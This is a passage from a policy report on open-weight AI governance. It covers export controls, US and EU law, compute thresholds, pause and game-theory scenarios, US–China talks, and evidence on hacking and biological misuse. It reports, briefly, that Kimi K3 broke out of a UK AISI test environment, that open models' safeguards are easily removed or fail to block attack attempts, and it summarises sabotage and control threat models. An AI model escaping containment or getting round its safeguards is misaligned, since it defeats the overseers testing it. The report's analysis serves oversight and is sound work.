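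*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke is more cautious in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. She thinks Beijing is allowing open releases for now while showing that it could stop them. The release of K3.1 Pro fits her reading better.

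### Where things stood in December

China's export list was still a draft on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The public consultation had ended on November 15, but the registration requirement remained in force.

Reuters reported in November that the United States had not banned any Chinese model nationwide but had instead tightened access to American chips. Officials were also discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by Hindustan Times). The US government itself had used a Chinese model on a website that lets people search proposed regulations.

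The congressional report, published the same month, recommends something more ambitious, a national program to build American open-weight models with public computing power, shared testing and guaranteed government customers. It also suggests letting American developers train on the outputs of closed American models. This would amount to legal distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to welcome.

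The US government was debating how to get more open models built while the Chinese government was giving itself the power to reduce the number, the opposite of what most people would have expected a year earlier.

### What American law allows

American export rules cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, but they exclude anything that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions. Open weights fit that description, so an American company that puts its weights online for everyone does not need an export license, even though people in China and Iran can download them.

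The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. It exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. Every strong open release therefore reduced what the rule covered.

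The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review, the rule was still in the regulations in July 2026, so the government could start enforcing it without notice. It also covers weights trained abroad in data centers built around American chips. In principle, it could apply to a Chinese model until the developer published it, but no Chinese model released so far has been large enough to be covered.

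Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. There are several candidates:

- **Private transfers.** Weights count as published only once everyone can get them. A company that sends them to a foreign hosting partner a week before release is still exporting technology.
- **Access to closed models.** The June order treated foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's computers as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether it is one, but Anthropic complied. Restricting access also makes distillation harder.
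- **Chips.** The US government can attach conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 it began requiring cloud companies that receive certain Nvidia chips in China to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.
- **The definition of "published".** The exemption is part of the Commerce Department's own regulations, and the department has narrowed it before. Since 2020 it has controlled certain files for 3D-printed guns even when they are freely available online.

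Keeping Chinese models out of the United States would take a different law. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, and *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says listing them would block Americans from using their technology without a license. That is doubtful for open models, because the Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads Moonshot's K3 sends the company nothing.

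The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from "foreign adversaries" that would suit the purpose better. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could probably also use it to stop American companies from hosting K3 or building products on the model.

### Are weights speech?

A ban on publishing weights would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled two to one that source code was speech and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint (censorship before publication). The court withdrew this ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they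 did. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

Judges have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read one another's code to learn from it, while nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a ban would interfere with that. A court could well follow *Corley* and ask whether the government had an important reason and avoided restricting much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule on models with a proven ability to hack would have a better chance of surviving than a ban on all large models. None of these cases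 was about weights, so the government could not be confident of winning.

Moonshot has much less constitutional protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights when they operate abroad. Americans who want to download a Chinese model are in a stronger position, because in 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad.

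But the Court also upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, largely because of the data TikTok collects. That argument would work against a chatbot hosted in China, but it is much weaker against a model that runs on an American company's own machines and sends no data to anyone.

### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The law covers any company that makes a model available in Europe, even if the model is free and the company is based elsewhere. Developers must document how their models work, help the businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

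Open-source developers are exempt from most of the paperwork, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for the exemption, a model's license must let people use, change and share it freely. Commission guidelines exclude licenses that require large users to get separate permission, so K3's license, which has special terms for large hosting businesses, would probably not qualify.

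The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer then has to test it for serious dangers, reduce them, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese models, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, are twice as big as that. A model that uses 104 billion weights for each token, as K3.1 Pro does, would reach the threshold after

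$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 104 \times 10^9} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

or 16 trillion tokens, not counting later refinement. DeepSeek-V3 learned from almost that many in 2024. China's proposed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take ten times as many.

The EU therefore does not prohibit open releases, but it requires the developers of the biggest open models to do much the same safety work as developers of closed ones. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could stop offering an open model in Europe, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The Commission may also find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European business. It has more influence over European companies that want to use the model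 without legal trouble.

### Should governments restrict open releases?

The case for restricting open releases rests on the fact that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes that users can remove a model's safety guardrails with very little effort. Even the companies concede in their open letter that developers lose control of weights after release.

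Ding and Anderson cite research by CrowdStrike, a security company, which found that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, although it did not attack anyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that governments, including those in Brussels and Beijing, are encouraging open models while leaving these risks largely unaddressed.

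The strongest argument on the other side is political. If only closed companies have good models, a single letter can turn those models off, as events in June showed. In their letter, the companies make a commercial version of this argument, that customers should not depend on one supplier or lose the knowledge they have built up. It is also hard to separate OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety concerns from their commercial interests when they lobby against cheaper Chinese rivals.

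Restrictions by one country may also just move customers elsewhere. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that cutting off foreign users creates demand for alternatives, which then tend to last. This is a better objection to restricting American models than Chinese ones, because nobody else now offers open models as good as China's.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the openness of each release depends on a risk assessment. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 by warning organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August. A few weeks' delay does little harm to an open developer and gives defenders time to fix the worst problems.

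Required testing and a short delay are easier to justify than a ban and more likely to survive in court. But they only work if someone can block a release after a bad test result, and no government has yet publicly told an open developer that its model is too dangerous to release.

### Could both governments close the supply?

The United States and China could each end most open releases at home, though the American government would face a legal fight. They may not both want to, because each has a reason to stay open if the other closes. If China stopped open releases, companies around the world would need a new source of open models, and the American program that Congress is considering would become much more attractive. If the United States stopped them, Chinese models would face even less competition.

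China and the United States could still restrict open releases at about the same time without any agreement. Beijing might want to protect valuable technology, and Washington might be frightened by a serious cyberattack. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop publishing their models. NTIA's *Geopolitical considerations*, part of an earlier US government study, also warned that American policy on weights could prompt other states to restrict open systems.

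Third countries would have the most to lose, because many of their national AI projects depend on weights from foreign developers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest at its launch, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. These countries could keep using the weights they have, but their models would fall further behind each month.

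Mistral, a French company, is the obvious alternative. Six national projects have built on its models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. National Law Review considers Mistral's best model a strong open model but not a frontier one. Mistral has also joined several other developers in a coalition to build open models, but Nvidia, an American company, leads it.

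Europe has more computing power than this modest position suggests. About 7 percent of its AI chips, working together for 100 days, could match the largest Chinese training runs. Experiments and later refinement would take more computing power, and Europe would still need the people and data that Moonshot and Z.ai have. But if the United States and China both stopped open releases, a determined European effort could probably restart them within a few years, unless Washington used its influence over the chip supply to block it.

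China could also partly close its supply by licensing weights to friendly governments and selling everyone else access over the internet. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of a new Shanghai-based AI cooperation organization in July, and it could help decide who gets weights and who gets only access. But each additional government with a copy increases the risk of a leak. Meta's experience with Llama suggests that weights shared with dozens of recipients would leak before long.

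For now, the supply of strong open models depends mainly on the Chinese government, which could stop most new releases on its own. American developers would be the most likely to fill the gap, so a lasting halt would also need the US government's cooperation, and perhaps Europe's after that. Two or three governments could therefore prevent a public successor to K3.1 Pro, though no group of governments could withdraw K3.1 Pro itself.

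## What happens to governance plans built on a US–China race?

Most plans for managing very advanced AI treat the United States and China as the two actors that matter. Some aim to keep America ahead, some to deter both countries from racing, and some to get them to stop together. National AI laws are less ambitious but rest on some of the same assumptions.

Governance plans built on a US–China race depend on four assumptions: only a few developers can reach the frontier; each has an owner whom a government can threaten, fine or negotiate with; the sites where they train are visible; and a lead lasts long enough to be useful. Open-weight releases have already made the last assumption doubtful. Decentralized training could eventually undermine the other three, but so far it has produced only models far below the frontier.

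### Keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead of China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027 and thought AI systems would then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there first, with the government eventually in charge. He argued that American labs protected their weights and research secrets so poorly that China could steal them. He called for security strong enough to keep out foreign spies, and for the biggest data centers to be built in the United States or allied countries. Plans like this usually come with export controls that deny China the best chips.

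In these plans, a US lead over China was supposed to provide safety as well as power. A lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and check that its systems were under control, but with only a month or two it would have to rush. Once its lead was secure, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for not building a superintelligence.

Open weights shorten America's lead over everyone at once. Guarding weights protects only the models whose developers want to keep the weights private. When Moonshot publishes a model about six months behind the best American ones, America's lead over any group with enough chips to run that model is also about six months, which is too short for the careful version of Aschenbrenner's plan.

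A defender of the plan could answer that the lead will grow once AI systems do most AI research, because the laboratory with the most chips will progress fastest. That may well happen, but the plan would then depend much more on computing power than on secrecy, and the leader would have to get through the dangerous period before anyone published a similar system.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China would never let an American project of this kind finish. They reason that a rival with superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and that everyone may die if it doesn't. A state that sees its rival getting close therefore has good reason to wreck the project first.

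Once both states understand this, neither gains much by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the superpowers.

The sabotage would start covertly, with spies reading the developers' messages, then hackers or insiders damaging a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a rival state could launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data center would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centers far from cities, make clear how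 they would respond to each kind of attack, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

A volunteer network is a much worse target for this strategy than a giant data center. Nobody would fire missiles at sixty homes and offices, and a crowd of volunteers has no leader who can promise to stop. But a volunteer network might be easier to sabotage. Covenant-72B accepted work from strangers, and Pluralis-8B could not have run without one company's servers, so a state's hackers would probably have less trouble with either than with a well-guarded laboratory.

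Open releases also change the motive for sabotage. Sabotage comes too late once the weights are public, and a state can't monopolize a model that its rival can download, though it can still gain an advantage by running more copies. The fear that somebody will lose control of a powerful system remains, and probably grows, because more people might be careless with one.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They rely on sabotage to deter superpowers, and on nonproliferation to stop terrorists and other rogue actors. Under their plan, governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that named each chip's recipient, and officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also report their rough location and switch themselves off if somebody smuggled them abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues admit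 that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publicly releasing a model that can help people build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it. Their plan can therefore allow open models below that limit, provided that governments enforce it.

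Others doubt that sabotage is a good basis for stability even between two states. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### Agreeing to limit training

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. Its main rules are:

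- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to enforce.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that did not join, and in serious cases would disrupt their projects by other means.

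The chip limit makes sense next to the training limit. If 16 H100s ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, a secret run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3} \approx 2.1 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

Better algorithms would soon make this calculation out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research.

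A research ban is hard to enforce against open collectives. Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But existing methods are public. And if AI systems learn to do the research, inspectors will have to monitor the machines that run them as well as the people.

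Published weights create a more urgent problem. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that they are reasonably safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need controls on inference too if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Governments could restrict access to a closed model, but for an open one they would have to police every computer powerful enough to run it. Such an agreement therefore has to come into force before anyone publishes a model that dangerous.

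Hendrycks and colleagues are skeptical of halts because armed forces want AI that can hack. They argue that no state will stop just because a test shows its model has that ability, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues agree about verification and devote most of their plan to it, but they concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

### Rules triggered by computing power

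The EU's extra duties for the largest models begin at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, begins at $10^{26}$. The California law requires developers above that level to report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but a loose collective would be unlikely to earn that much.

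| Training run | FLOP | MIRI's proposed agreement | EU law | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | Needs approval | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Covenant-72B | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Needs approval | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Prohibited | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Largest Chinese models released by October 2026 | About $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Prohibited | Covered | Below threshold |
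| Grok 4 | About $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Prohibited | Covered | Covered |

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* traces California's figure to President Biden's executive order on AI and to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The essay treats the figure as a rough way of saying "the biggest companies" but argues that no such threshold is likely to last. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to exempt those developers, it will miss smaller models that have become just as capable. In the essay's example, models with only 8 billion weights matched GPT-4 on some important benchmarks 18 months after its release.

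At a threefold improvement each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today could be trained with $10^{25}$ in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

In a little over two years, a model as capable as one covered by California's law today would therefore fall below the EU's lower threshold. Lawmakers can update the thresholds or use capability instead, which is harder to measure before training. Later drafts of SB 1047 combined the FLOP threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million.

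Rahman (2026) concludes in the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that determined developers could evade compute rules by spreading training over many sites. The paper recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and setting thresholds for memory as well as computing power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a much more skeptical argument from Mueller that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns only that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier.

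### How well the assumptions hold

| Assumption | Which plans need it most | Open-weight releases | Decentralized training | Collectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | All four | Holds for training new frontier models, fails for altering released ones | Holds so far, because the networks' runs are much smaller | Holds so far, because they lack money and chips |
| Identifiable owner | Sabotage, training limits, compute rules | Holds until release, fails afterwards | Holds so far, because a company coordinates each large run | Mostly holds, because the main groups are companies |
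| Visible sites | Sabotage, training limits | Holds for training, fails for running smaller models | Fails for small runs, probably holds at the frontier | Depends on whose machines they use |
| A lead that lasts | Keeping a lead | Fails, with a lag of about six months | Holds so far | Published methods help followers, but more slowly than published weights |

Most of the failures come from open weights, and most begin the day the weights are released. Decentralized training would be harder for governments to deal with if it reached the frontier, because it could make the developers hard to locate. But a project that recruits strangers has to advertise, and governments can see those advertisements.

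The strongest defense of the existing plans is that chip controls still work. Running a free model takes hardware, and so does training its successor. The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai in late 2026 suggest that losing access to American chips hurts even companies with good researchers and plenty of published work to draw on. Governments can also keep watching the biggest chip buyers after those buyers spread their chips over several sites. Transformer suggests that cloud companies could share customer information so that nobody could avoid attention by renting from several of them.

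Export controls, however, apply only when chips cross a border or when foreigners use them, and most of the world's AI chips belong to American companies. A university in Ohio does not need an export license to contribute its servers to an open training run. To stop the university, the US government would have to regulate its own citizens' computers, which is politically much harder than restricting sales to China. Chip shortages also give Chinese developers a reason to find methods that use less compute, and once they publish these methods, anyone can use them.

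Another defense, that a network far below the frontier may not matter, is mostly right for a contest between two states but does not cover misuse by amateurs. The Pentagon need not worry if volunteers train something like an older DeepSeek model, because it can buy a much better one. But a model that can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon is dangerous however far behind the frontier it is. Hendrycks and colleagues' limit on virology skills is meant for such cases, and a slow network could eventually train a model that crosses it.

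### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the United States and China stop frontier training for twelve months, while open-weight developers, who are four months behind, continue. If these developers can advance independently at the frontier's pre-pause pace, they will reach the paused frontier in four months and be eight months ahead of it when the pause ends. If they depend on distillation or on the leaders' new methods, they will get close and then stall, because they will have nothing better to copy.

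The truth is probably somewhere in between. If open developers start $L$ months behind and move at a fraction $s$ of the frontier's earlier speed, they need $L/s$ months to catch up:

| Speed without the leaders' help | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the frontier was | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half as fast | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
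| A quarter as fast | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

With a more realistic lag of six months, developers moving at half speed would catch up just as the pause ended. Nobody knows the right value of $s$, because open developers have never led.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on who is exempt. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are in China, so a pause that Beijing enforced on all its companies would also stop the strongest open developers. The example fits a treaty that applies only to closed laboratories, or a voluntary pause by American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If China also paused but the two countries did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Published weights could shorten this, because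 a company in France or South Korea could start with Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of training a model from scratch.

Volunteer networks would need longer still, but they would also benefit, because the frontier would stop moving away from them. If decentralized runs keep growing 20 times a year and frontier runs 5 times, a 3,000-fold gap in compute takes about 5.8 years to close. With the frontier paused, it takes

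$$\frac{\ln 3000}{\ln 20} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

Better algorithms would shorten this further. The calculation is generous to the networks because it assumes they could grow nearly to Bitcoin's size without governments intervening. Still, it shows that the length of a pause matters, since governments could probably ignore volunteer networks for a year but not for decades. A pause that long would be unlikely to hold without something like the worldwide limits on chips and research that Scher and colleagues propose, extreme as those limits look.

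For people who want AI development to slow down, a short pause is easier to defend than a long one. Even if open developers catch up after six months, security teams will have had six months to fix software, and researchers will have had time to study the newest models. If a pause lasts longer than others need to catch up, the developers who paused lose their lead, unless the pause also covers those others.

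The leaders would keep their lead longer if they slowed down than if they stopped. If they moved at half their old speed and independent open developers kept going at the old speed, a four-month gap would take eight months to close. The leaders would also keep producing new methods and better models to distill from, so developers who rely on these would keep advancing but stay behind.

### Two racers and an outsider

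The effect of outsiders on the race itself is harder to work out, but game theory can help. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as two players. In the simplest version, the economy grows fastest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes competition worse.

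Root finds some room for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. These risks could give the players a reason to work together to stop the technology from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to cooperate against proliferation, but are more optimistic about sabotage because they hope the threat of it will be enough.

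*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents an earlier, simpler RAND model in which two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or rush and neglect safety. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of rushing, both tend to rush. If the perceived risks are larger, both may still rush, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI.

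Invented numbers show how much depends on that assumption. Say that being first is worth 100 points to a country and being second is worth nothing. If a country that rushed gets there first, the resulting accidents cost both countries 60 points. A country that rushes alone has a 75 percent chance of winning, and otherwise the odds are even. On average, the United States would then get:

| | China holds back | China rushes |
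|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 50 | −20 |
| US rushes | 30 | −10 |

The United States and China each do better by matching the other, whether the other holds back or rushes. An agreement to hold back can therefore last as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

Now add an outsider, perhaps an open-weight developer in a third country. If both countries hold back, the outsider rushes and wins with probability $r$, which costs each country 60 points. To keep things simple, assume that the outsider always loses if either country rushes. Holding back together is now worth

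$$50(1-r) - 60r = 50 - 110r$$

This falls below 30, the payoff from rushing alone, once $r$ exceeds about 18 percent. A one-in-five chance that somebody else would build AGI anyway is therefore enough to break the agreement, even though the two countries trust each other as much as before.

The exact percentage means nothing, but the example shows how outsiders change the two countries' incentives to cooperate. The countries have less reason to hold back while outsiders remain free to continue, but more reason to work together to stop the outsiders, because both gain when $r$ falls and neither can easily lower it alone. Root's result is about this second kind of cooperation. Open releases might also make the race a little less intense by reducing the value of first place, since a country that came second would not have to wait long for a similar model.

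### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while China's announcement calls them an AI dialogue.

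On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims as preventing misunderstandings, keeping humans in command of AI, and comparing ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's formal session planned for November.

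The race continued. The US rule barring Chinese companies from using advanced chips in third countries took effect on the day of the meeting, and China had threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In his summit speech, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. That makes a training limit like MIRI's look very unlikely while he is president.

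The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

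A reporting system of this kind suits closed laboratories best, because they can see what their models are doing. Criminals who run Kimi K3 on rented servers will not report themselves, but the channel could still be very useful after an attack. If criminals used a Chinese open model to shut down an American hospital, officials in Washington might suspect the Chinese government, and a quick call could help prevent retaliation against the wrong target.

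Talks about testing could do more to prevent such an attack, but only if the two governments included open developers, whom the US testing framework from August left out. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss this in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

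## Would it be safer, and what could governance rely on?

If no government could decide who gets frontier AI, it would be harder for one company or state to dominate everyone else with it, but easier for a small group to cause serious harm. Which effect would matter more depends largely on how well societies can defend themselves. Governments can work on those defenses without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

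### The case that it would be safer

The main hope is that nobody would hold decisive power. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most schools relied on a few companies' models, those companies would shape how a generation of students sees the world. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, worries more about armed forces. He thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects safety laws to exempt them.

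The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, since the US government took two leading models offline in June by sending a letter. But open weights would only partly solve the problem, because whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies.

Long also expects less rivalry between states, for two reasons. A country that could use and help shape a strong shared model would have less reason to fear being left behind, and states would gain little by racing a network with more computing power than any company. No such network exists, so the second argument can't be tested yet. The first is plausible but untested. In November 2026, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the United States and China were still fighting over chips.

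There is better evidence that openness helps outsiders check a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Long's claim that a public training recipe would remove the risk of hidden harmful behavior altogether is too strong, because a contributor can send in a harmful update even if all the training text is public. Long's scheme would also keep anyone from extracting the weights, so outsiders could not examine them as they examined R1's.

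More people could also build defenses. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines to look for security flaws without sending patient data to anyone. Buterin's version of d/acc would direct money and talent to technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and software mathematically proven to work as intended.

He wants these to work without a central authority. He thinks a world where attack is easy ends in either catastrophe or permanent rule by whoever offers protection. He criticizes supporters of decentralized AI who pay too little attention to defense. So even the best-known advocate of d/acc does not think spreading AI is enough to make people safe.

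### The case that it would be more dangerous

The argument about misuse depends on three assumptions: that some people want to cause mass harm, that open models would help them substantially, and that nobody could cut off this help. Hardly anyone disputes the first, and the third is nearly as well supported. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

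Safeguards can also fail by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, warns that ordinary retraining on harmless data can weaken safeguards. Any fix the original developer then publishes protects only the users who choose to install it.

Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

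The evidence that open models can help attackers is strongest for hacking. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network should be harder to break into, though criminals can try many networks.

### What the biology experiments found

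For biological weapons, the evidence is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were asked to produce was a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy.

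The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters, and 76 people to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but that could also be chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Both groups rated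 YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models are also old. GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's last weeks, and open-weight models have since caught up with it. The trial is therefore better evidence about last year's open models than about K3.1 Pro.

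*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90 percent of participants said safeguards caused them little difficulty. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI also finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and answering open-ended questions.

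The most likely explanation is that AI supplies knowledge much better than it teaches manual skill. If so, the laboratory trial probably understates the risk from people who already have that skill. Hong and colleagues tested only beginners, but they note that trained users can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Making open weights harder to misuse

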